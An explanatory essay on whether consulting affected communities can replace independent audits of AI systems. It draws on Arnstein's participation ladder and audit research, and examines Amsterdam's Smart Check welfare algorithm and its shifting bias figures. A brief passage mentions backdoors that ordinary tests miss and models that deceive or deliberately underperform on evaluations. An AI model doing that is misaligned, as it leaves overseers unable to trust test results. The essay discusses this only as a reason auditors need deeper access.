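# Can Consulting Affected Communities Replace Independent Verification of AI Systems?

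## What consultation and independent verification each set out to show

People who build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly respond to doubts about a system by asking the people it affects what they think of it, or by having someone independent test it. The two practices developed separately, consultation mainly in town planning and workplace design, and independent verification in accounting and product inspection. Both are now discussed in debates about chatbots, hiring software and the programs that public bodies use to allocate services.

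Suppose a city buys software that ranks households waiting for social housing, and some of those households object. The city might reply that it consulted people on the waiting list before it switched the software on, or that an outside laboratory tested the software and found no fault. These replies are evidence for different things. The first is a claim that certain residents heard a description of the software and gave certain opinions of it, which a sceptic could check against minutes and survey forms. The second is a claim about what the software did when somebody tried it, such as whether it gave equal points to households in equal need. Neither claim follows from the other, because residents may welcome a ranking that adds up their points wrongly, and software that adds them up correctly may apply a rule that most residents think unjust.

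### Consultation, shared decisions and community control

An affected community is the people whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it or chose it. For the housing software, that includes families who will never see its screen. Consultation means asking these people for their views, experience or preferences while someone else keeps the decision. Stronger forms of participation give them a share in the decision, and the usual classification of these forms is still the one in Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and took many of her examples from it.

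Arnstein arranged participation in eight rungs according to how much power citizens have over the result. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" the participants, who decide nothing. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The middle three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people on those rungs may hear and be heard but cannot make officials act on what they say. Placation gives them seats on a board or a right to advise, but officials still judge the advice. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials who had already drawn up a proposal told 300 residents that their attendance was participation in planning, then called for a show of hands for and against a health clinic.

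Consultation as defined above covers the consultation and placation rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Shared decision-making starts at partnership, where citizens and officials negotiate ground rules that neither side can change alone. In Philadelphia, a residents' council won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Community control, in the strict sense of Arnstein's top rung, means that residents run the programme and can negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it. No Model Cities project reached that rung, because city councils kept the final say, but New Haven's Hill neighbourhood reached the one below, with eleven of twenty-one seats.

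Much participation in AI is tokenistic. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people, nine of them practitioners in commercial AI labs, and concluded that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power. The OECD's *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay whose authors write in their own name, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities only on narrow details of implementation. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) labelled only six of 131 projects as public consultation and 39 as led by communities, but this count cannot show how common mere consultation is, because he left out projects that gave participants no documented way to influence decisions.

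The ladder ranks participation by how much power residents have, not by whether they are right about how something works. Even low on the ladder, residents can correct experts. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation can also mislead. Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers put playgrounds for small children at the top of their wish lists, when most of them did not know what else they could have asked for, such as free health insurance.

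Moving up Arnstein's ladder of participation gives residents more power over decisions, but it does not settle factual questions. A tenants' board with full control of the housing software would still have to find out whether the software adds up the points correctly. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when the residents' group had the money to hire and fire its own technicians. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls consultation potentially necessary but insufficient where officials keep control of the agenda, the data and the criteria of success.

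### What makes a check independent verification

Independent verification means that someone outside the control of both the developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) tests a stated claim about the system against evidence. An audit systematically evaluates a system against a stated claim, rule or standard, and may or may not be independent. An outsider can rely on a check only if it has five parts: a claim, a method, access, independence and a published result.

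Independent verification needs a specific claim to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a figure for the computing power used to train a model, which is either right or wrong. Claims that a system is "safe" or "fair" are too loose to test until someone says what would count against them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they may conclude. For example, a good score on graduate-level science questions shows little beyond how well a model answers such questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks that independent tests can check companies' claims about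 their models but that the science is too young to certify any system as safe.

Method covers how the tester picks cases, scores them and decides what counts as a failure. An auditor of the housing software might file pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's surname. Even a careful method can measure the wrong thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score rather than the quality they meant to measure.

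Access limits which methods an auditor can use. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and examine its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), code, data or records. Definitions of white-box access vary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "white-box" only for access to the model's inner workings and the freedom to train it further, and call access to documents, source code and training data "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box. So when a company announces that it gave an auditor "white-box access", the auditor may or may not have seen the training data.

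Black-box access is enough for much useful work, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. But nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues explain that ordinary test sets can therefore miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often got black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

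Auditors also differ in how independent they are of the organisation they check. Employees carry out an internal audit. In a contracted audit, the developer or deployer hires a firm. A fully outside audit is done by people with no job or contract with either, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist. Calling an audit "third party" does not make clear which kind it was. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people apply the term to a paid consultant whom others would not call external. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department.

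Insiders can open any file, but their employer has a stake in the answer. Raji and colleagues add that internal audits tend to focus on the concerns of regulators and customers and to leave out people who are affected by a product but do not use it. Outsiders have no such stake, but they often see no more than the public does. Contracted auditors get access through an agreement that may let the client choose the question or withhold the report. An audit on such terms is not independent verification as defined above, because the client controls what the auditor can find or disclose. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry.

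Verification also involves publication, which is easily forgotten. In accounting, *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes assurance as involving a practitioner who checks the information, a party responsible for it, and users of the report, at least one of whom must be someone other than the responsible party. A report that goes only to the company it concerns fails that condition, but some secrecy is allowed. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted summaries for the public, provided the full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Diakopoulos argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that even a published audit only gives other people information they may or may not act on, and does not by itself hold anyone to account.

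Some exercises combine consultation with testing. In a participatory audit, affected people or ordinary users choose what to test, do the testing or judge the results. Public red-teaming invites ordinary people to try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A collective constitution is a set of written principles for a model's behaviour that a developer draws from public input and uses in training. Whether any of these amounts to independent verification depends on whether there was a definite claim to test, how much the testers could see, who controlled them and who published the outcome, rather than on public involvement.

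### Six kinds of failure

Evidence that an AI system has failed can appear in one person's life, in thousands of case files, or inside software that nobody has examined. A method that is good at finding one kind of failure may be nearly useless for finding another, so it helps to distinguish them.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | Nobody should use the system for this task, however well it works | A school has cameras grade pupils' attentiveness, and families object to the grading itself |
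| Harm in context | An output or practice does damage that only knowledge of a place, language or group reveals | A health chatbot uses a word for disability that is neutral in the capital and an insult in one region |
| Unequal error | Mistakes fall more often on one group, which shows only when someone compares many cases | A telephone booking system mishears callers with one accent twice as often as other callers |
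| Departure from stated rules | The system does not do what its developer or deployer says it does | A landlord promises that the screening software ignores postcodes, and it uses them |
| Hidden or rare behaviour | The system has a dangerous ability, tendency or flaw that ordinary use seldom or never shows | A voice-controlled lock opens for anyone who speaks one odd phrase |
| Harm to judgement | The system misleads or flatters people, so those it harms may rate it well | A savings chatbot praises every plan its users propose, and they give it five stars |

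One system can fail in several of these ways at once. The housing software might rank households by a rule that residents reject and also misapply that rule to large families, and fixing either problem would leave the other in place.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

Whether consultation can replace independent verification depends on what the replacement has to do. One possible requirement is that it find the same failures. Researchers can study this by using both methods on the same system, or on similar ones, and comparing the failures each finds. The answer may well differ between rows of the table.

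Another meaning of "replace" is that consultation gives the same assurance as verification to outsiders, who did not take part and have no particular reason to trust the developer. Consultation can fail to do this even when it finds faults. Suppose a tenant at a public meeting spots a real error in the points and the city says it has corrected it. A judge, an insurer or a tenant in the next district then has only the city's word for the correction. Brundage and colleagues rest much of their case for outside audits on this problem, arguing that other parties are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an AI industry body, also recognises the distinction, listing added independence and extra expertise as separate benefits of third-party assessment. Conversely, a sound test report may satisfy the insurer but leave residents no less opposed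 to the ranking. Critics speak of participation-washing when an organisation presents a consultation as proof of influence or safety that it did not provide, and of audit-washing when it does the same with a narrow, conflicted or weak audit.

"Substitute" can also mean satisfying the same legal duty, in which case the answer depends on the wording of the law. A city that is required by statute to consult tenants cannot meet that duty with an audit, however good, or meet a requirement for an outside test by holding public meetings. It can also comply fully with a duty to consult without learning whether its software adds up the points correctly.

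## Four views on whether one can replace the other

Few people argue outright that a public consultation can replace an independent test. The harsher critics of audits tend to call them incomplete rather than useless. Advocates of outside testing mostly argue against companies that check themselves, and say little about public meetings. The two groups disagree about how much each practice is worth, which matters to a city that has money for only one.

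### Affected people are the best judges of harm

The case for relying on affected people starts from what they learn by living with a system. A family on the housing list might know that the application form fails on old phones, that caseworkers never correct a wrong score and that several neighbours have given up applying. A tester who looks only at the ranking would find none of this. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum make this argument in *Community-led AI Audits*. They are auditors themselves, from the Eticas Foundation, which has examined prison, insurance and ride-hailing software in Spain. They point out that auditors test only the hypotheses they think of. People who deal with a system every day know its quirks and may be able to guess what it will do with a given input.

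Affected people also have a claim to say what counts as harm. Raji and colleagues, who otherwise advocate outside audits, note that official definitions of hate speech often differ sharply from how its targets understand it, and that moderation tools built on the official definitions have censored the users they should protect. Similarly, makers of policing software attend to the officers who use it, while the residents whose safety is at stake may want something else. On this argument, affected people decide what a tester should look for, as well as supplying clues.

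The other half of the case is that experts measure what is easy to measure. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, told a National Academies workshop that the choice of measurement shapes what counts as a risk, how severe it seems and how people judge the remedies. Raji and colleagues cite critics who accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software firm HireVue of focusing on fairness scores while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all. The companies ran or commissioned those evaluations, so the criticism is stronger evidence against self-auditing than against outside testing.

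The bluntest attack is *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog site of a machine-learning conference. It begins with the choice of fairness measure. Dozens exist, and a system often cannot satisfy them all at once. Suppose a tool predicts which tenants will fall behind with their rent, and that 40 in every 100 do so in the east of a city but only 20 in 100 in the west. In both districts, the tool finds three quarters of these tenants, and three quarters of the people it flags do fall behind. It will wrongly flag 10 of the 60 reliable tenants in the east, or one in six, and 5 of the 80 in the west, or one in sixteen. An auditor can call the tool even-handed by reporting how often its flags are right, or biased against the east by reporting how often it flags reliable tenants. The post argues that a firm working for the tool's owner will tend to favour whichever measure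 the tool passes.

The post also criticizes fairness measures for describing the software and leaving out the world around it. A hiring program may treat equally qualified men and women alike and still pass on any inequality in who was able to get those qualifications. A company can also show a completed audit to a court, a regulator or its own staff as proof of diligence, which makes further criticism easier to dismiss. The post concludes, "The answer is participation", meaning documentation that communities help to write, rights to challenge decisions and obtain remedies, and the power to refuse a system.

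The post offers arguments rather than measurements, and some of its reasoning also supports independent auditing. If auditors choose flattering measures because the client pays them, an auditor the client does not control would be as natural a remedy as participation. The post also keeps a role for audits, for instance as thresholds that bar a system from use when one group suffers far more errors than another.

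Relying on affected people would look much weaker if those whom a system seriously harmed regularly couldn't tell that it had harmed them. In one such example, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues audited RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and found that the people it affected most directly were the least aware that it existed. Evidence that people rate harmful systems as highly as harmless ones would also count against this view.

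### Only a test with adequate access can establish what a system does

The main argument for testing is that opinions, however sincere, cannot answer questions that require a comparison. For example, a tenant whom the housing software ranks low cannot know whether the same application would have ranked higher under a different surname.

Raji and colleagues add that communities that notice a problem often struggle to find concrete evidence of it, and may lack the vocabulary to report it even when an organisation represents them. They suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that regulators can use complaints to decide what to audit and then use the audits to establish whether there is a problem. In support, they cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes fared at later inspections. But they also warn that complaints come unevenly,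 since residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to a city hotline.

They also want the auditor to ask a narrow question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, a US anti-discrimination law. People at a public meeting may raise such a question but cannot answer it there. Consulting communities as part of a company's own impact assessment doesn't solve the problem of self-checking either, because the company's staff arrange the conversations and interpret what they hear.

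Brundage and colleagues extend this argument for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies may use some dangerous systems only internally, and they may withhold details of safeguards so that criminals cannot exploit them. A model may also give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on a test, which would make its visible behaviour a poor guide to what it can do. Ordinary users and outside testers who have only the public product cannot usefully judge any of this, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff.

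Their proposal grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two are not yet feasible, so by their own account no auditor can yet rule out such deception.

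The idea has nonetheless gained powerful supporters. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would place outside evaluators inside the leading labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a different design, in which government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to check whether systems meet them. AI companies could opt in to gain a mark of trust and some legal clarity.

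Most of these people criticise company self-assessment rather than consultation. Their argument extends easily to consultation run by the company, which decides whom to ask and what to show them, but less easily to cases where residents organise themselves and publish what they find.

The case for testing would be weaker if independent auditors with good access kept passing systems that affected people then showed to be causing the kind of harm the auditors had set out to detect. It would also be weaker if people's reports matched test results so closely that the tests added nothing.

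### The two answer different questions

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) want more participation in AI, but much of their paper, *Power to the People?*, is about its limits. They write that participation suits particular purposes and cannot solve every problem. Above all, they deny that activities a private company convenes can replace democratic politics. People at a company's workshop are there only by invitation, whereas citizens have rights and decision-makers who answer to them. Workshops also never include everyone, and those left out are typically the worst off, such as people who read poorly or have no time to attend.

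One case that Birhane and colleagues discuss bears on independent testing, though they do not address such testing directly. A team of researchers devised group exercises for documenting the data behind AI systems, with set roles and clear tasks for participants. Birhane and colleagues accept that these exercises can improve the data. But they object that participants get little or no chance to question the system's purpose, and that better image recognition aimed at refugees would still harm those refugees. Such participation might reduce errors without correcting a wrong purpose, the same gap that critics find in technical audits.

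The method that Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe shows most clearly how communities and auditors might divide the work. It has nine steps, from choosing a system to making recommendations, and the community's role depends on the technique. Community members help design and take part in experiments where real users try out a system under controlled conditions. They advise and observe when auditors collect outputs automatically or read source code. Sometimes each side provides something the other could not get alone. Under European data-protection law, people can demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them, so a group of willing residents can obtain records that the company would never give an auditor, and the auditors can then analyse them. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues are wary of schemes that simply pass the job of auditing to individual users, who may not know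 how to investigate a system or build a case from what they have seen.

CDT reaches a similar position by asking what an assessment is for. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) sorts assessments by how broad a question they ask and how independent the assessor is, and notes that the two can vary separately. In red-teaming, for example, a team looking for unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways, but a team checking whether a particular safeguard holds may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Bogen concludes that no single group of assessors, breadth of question or degree of independence can meet every goal.

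By September 2026, CDT was applying this reasoning to the new enthusiasm for outside testing. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but adds that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring software as an example of a mandate that looks too narrow. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, on the European Union's AI law, recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties and, separately, participatory audits that include affected communities.

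The view that both practices are needed is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves the difficult cases open. It doesn't settle which one the city should pay for if it can afford only one, or whom to believe when residents report harm and the auditor finds none. It does imply that each method finds failures the other misses, which researchers could test by applying both to the same systems. If both methods found much the same failures, or one found nearly everything the other did and more, the case for always doing both would fail.

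### Neither protects anyone without the power to stop a system

Van Geuns, a human-rights lawyer, thinks the argument over methods misses the point. *Beyond the Façade* (2025) describes both participation and audits as ways of absorbing criticism. An organisation collects complaints, turns them into an unthreatening report and then presents it as proof that something is happening. It funds an advisory council but keeps the right to ignore it, or sets up an ethics panel and disbands it when the questions become inconvenient. In discussing audits, van Geuns writes of AI systems that "we must be able to dismantle them". The essay calls for public oversight boards with a legal veto over uses of AI, and for audits that can legally force a system out of service.

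Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, make the case about participation but not about audits, and they do not ask for vetoes. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People already work for machine learning when they label images or click on things, usually without pay and often without knowing it. Consultation tends to be brief and top-down, and where a city requires a workshop before it grants a permit, the workshop can become a performance whose results the experts ignore. Participation as justice means long partnerships that give people some recourse, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company with a product to sell can manage it.

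They also give an economic reason for expecting little from consultation. Software makes money because companies can sell it in new places at almost no extra cost, whereas consulting people properly costs money in each place. A company may therefore consult people while designing a product, then sell it to cities whose residents it never consulted. The original consultation becomes less informative about the system as it spreads.

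People with quite different views accept part of this. Bogen said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Birhane and colleagues describe a community that could refuse. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated hundreds of hours of their language, then kept the recordings from companies, on the principle that any technology built from them should be made by Māori and benefit Māori first. They could refuse because they held the data, whereas families on a housing list hold nothing that the city needs.

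A veto, like the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder, does not give people knowledge of how a system behaves, so they might stop a harmless system and let a harmful one run. Van Geuns partly answers this objection by asking for binding audits as well as vetoes, but an audit that can shut a system down needs to be more reliable than one that only informs people, because its mistakes do more harm.

Some evidence already counts against the strong form of the claim. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigators, including journalists and academics with no authority over the companies, with helping to bring about voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the redesign or withdrawal of algorithms. A defender could reply that these changes came from courts and public anger, which are also forms of power. That is fair, but it still means that people without a veto can sometimes get a system changed.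 A comparison of bodies that hold a veto with bodies that can only advise would provide better evidence. If the systems they oversaw turned out equally harmful, the veto would not be what protects people.

### Where the views part

How much affected people can see is a factual question, and the answer probably differs from one failure to another. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues say affected people have a feel for how a system behaves, while Raji and colleagues stress that they struggle to prove anything. Both can be right, because some failures are visible in a single case and others are not. Someone who reads a regional insult in a chatbot's reply knows at once what is wrong with it, but a caller misheard by a booking system cannot tell whether it mishears people with the same accent more often than average.

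Everyone agrees that outsiders miss things too, but they explain it differently. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues blame a lack of local knowledge, CDT blames rules and proposals that define the auditor's job too narrowly, and Brundage and colleagues blame poor access. Only the first explanation makes public involvement the natural remedy. CDT has noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, which could leave out harm to civil rights. Brundage and colleagues would include addiction and self-harm in their audits, but they would audit only the companies that develop the most advanced models, not those that only use them. They say that checks on particular sectors and deployments would have to cover the rest, so a housing office that used such a model would need its own audit.

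A separate dispute is whether public input changes what a model does. Van Geuns complains that organisations count participants and meetings without asking whether the consultation had any effect. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that some benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of empowerment, come slowly and are missed by crude measures. That is a reasonable defence of participation in general, but it does not support a developer's claim that the public's principles now guide its model, because that claim is about the model's behaviour. Participants can confirm that their principle is on the list, but testing is needed to establish whether the model follows it.

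Advocates of testing have a similar problem with the word "independent". Raji and colleagues think an audit on terms the client controls may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal on this ground, because it would let developers hire their own auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found many open questions about the field's independence and the state of its science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators.

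The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But if most auditors do depend on their clients, the public is choosing between consultation and a weaker kind of audit than advocates of independent verification describe.

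The remaining dispute is whether consulting communities makes independent verification less likely, or the reverse. According to the post on ICLR Blogposts, an audit can end a debate because regulators see the report and look no further, and residents are too tired to go on. Birhane and colleagues mention critics in other fields who thought enthusiasm for participation was pushing out approaches that would have done more for equality. Anyone who recommends both practices has to assume that neither effect is common. Amsterdam's welfare check went through both, which shows that one need not exclude the other, but a single case cannot show how often it does. To find out, researchers would have to compare organisations that held a consultation with similar ones that did not, and see which went on to commission a test.

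## One system that went through both: Amsterdam's welfare check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a program called Smart Check (Slimme Check) to help decide which applications for social assistance its staff should investigate. Before using it on real applicants, the city put the plan to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked privacy and consulting experts to review it, and tested the program for bias. The case is about as close to a side-by-side comparison of consultation and testing as anyone has documented in detail, although journalists ran the independent tests only after the city had given up on the program.

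### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and can pass a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city welfare adviser's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look, so that fewer people were investigated and a larger share of those who were had made real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

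Officials knew that such a system could do serious harm. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, says the model used 15 pieces of information, or features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went for further checks. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

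The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model could learn the same bias, and the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement. The past cases also differed from the population the model would screen. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of benefit recipients. A model trained on these cases is likely to flag too many people.

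### The experts approved and the recipients refused

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but none of them clearly counts as an independent verifier. The data protection officer worked for the city. Computable reported that the national privacy regulator had doubts about the post because its holder apparently also worked as a privacy officer, and so had to check policies that the same person had helped write. The commission is one of the city's own advisory boards, and Deloitte had a €35,000 contract. The Pulitzer Center article mentions no tests by any of them, so their approval may have meant only that the plan looked lawful and well documented.

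The Participation Council had up to 15 members, drawn from benefit recipients and organisations that spoke for them. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, explaining the program's purpose, its data and the bias analysis they had done so far. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s.

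In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research site, lists three objections. The council thought treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

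The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued the project, so in Arnstein's terms this was placation. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

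The second objection is debatable. Smart Check looked for incorrect applications of all kinds, including innocent mistakes, so the 3% figure for fraud covers only part of what the city hoped to catch. The third objection was well founded. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

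### Four ways to count the same mistakes

The city first tested a working model in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. It ran the model on applications from the previous year and had staff re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

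Figures that Lighthouse Reports published on the original model show how much that verdict depends on the choice of measure. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346 (34.58%) and be wrong about 137 of those (39.60%). Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530 (53.04%) and be wrong about 177 of those (33.33%).

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
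| Flagged, as a share of the whole group (compared in "statistical parity") | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged ("false discovery rate") | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group ("false positive share") | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate ("false positive rate") | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

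So a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch people were more likely to be flagged. Both are true because the first measure divides wrong flags by all flags, while the second divides them by all applicants with nothing to investigate. In the last two rows, the 137 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants are 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so that group had about 530 people. The same calculation gives about 403 for the non-Dutch group. This means staff judged that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved a closer look. That difference is part of the reason flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often, but the model flagged so many non-Dutch applicants that it also flagged a larger share of those with nothing to investigate.

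This difference between the groups makes it impossible to equalise every measure, as the different rates of rent arrears did in the earlier example of the two districts. Even so, a model that made no mistakes would have flagged 47% of one group and 60% of the other, and every gap in the table would have been smaller. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias on one measure invariably increases it on another.

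All these figures also depend on staff having judged correctly which applications deserved investigation. If staff were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, more non-Dutch people were wrongly flagged than the table shows.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It regarded the false discovery rate as more a measure of efficiency. Testing can show how a model performs on each measure but not which measure matters most, and benefit recipients have at least as good a claim as data scientists to help decide that.

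The city also tested its own caseworkers in the same way, which is unusual. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### The bias changed direction

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and the traits that distinguished non-Western applicants.

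This worked on the city's chosen measure, as the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and the city did not try to correct any other bias, so men fared no better than before. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced that Smart Check treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked out applications better than a member of staff. It published both claims on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Algorithm Register, a government website that tells the public about such systems. The page, last changed in September 2025, lists the program as out of use, but both claims are still there.

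Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, was not persuaded. He wrote to officials that reweighting might remove the bias against migrants as a whole but leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past.

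The live pilot ran from April to August 2023. Applicants learned about it from the application form and could opt out, but none did, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025). Çapkurt is a legal scholar and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved the project. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about a quarter. Staff then reviewed each flagged application with a checklist before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

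This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. In the first test, it had been biased against men and people who weren't Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess flags, since the threshold was probably too low for a population in which errors were much rarer than in the training data. It found the reversal in bias harder to explain. Chance may have played some part, because dividing 408 flagged applications by sex or nationality leaves small groups.

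The city and the journalists disagree about whether the program worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to Open Research Amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no manual decisions from the same months to compare it with.

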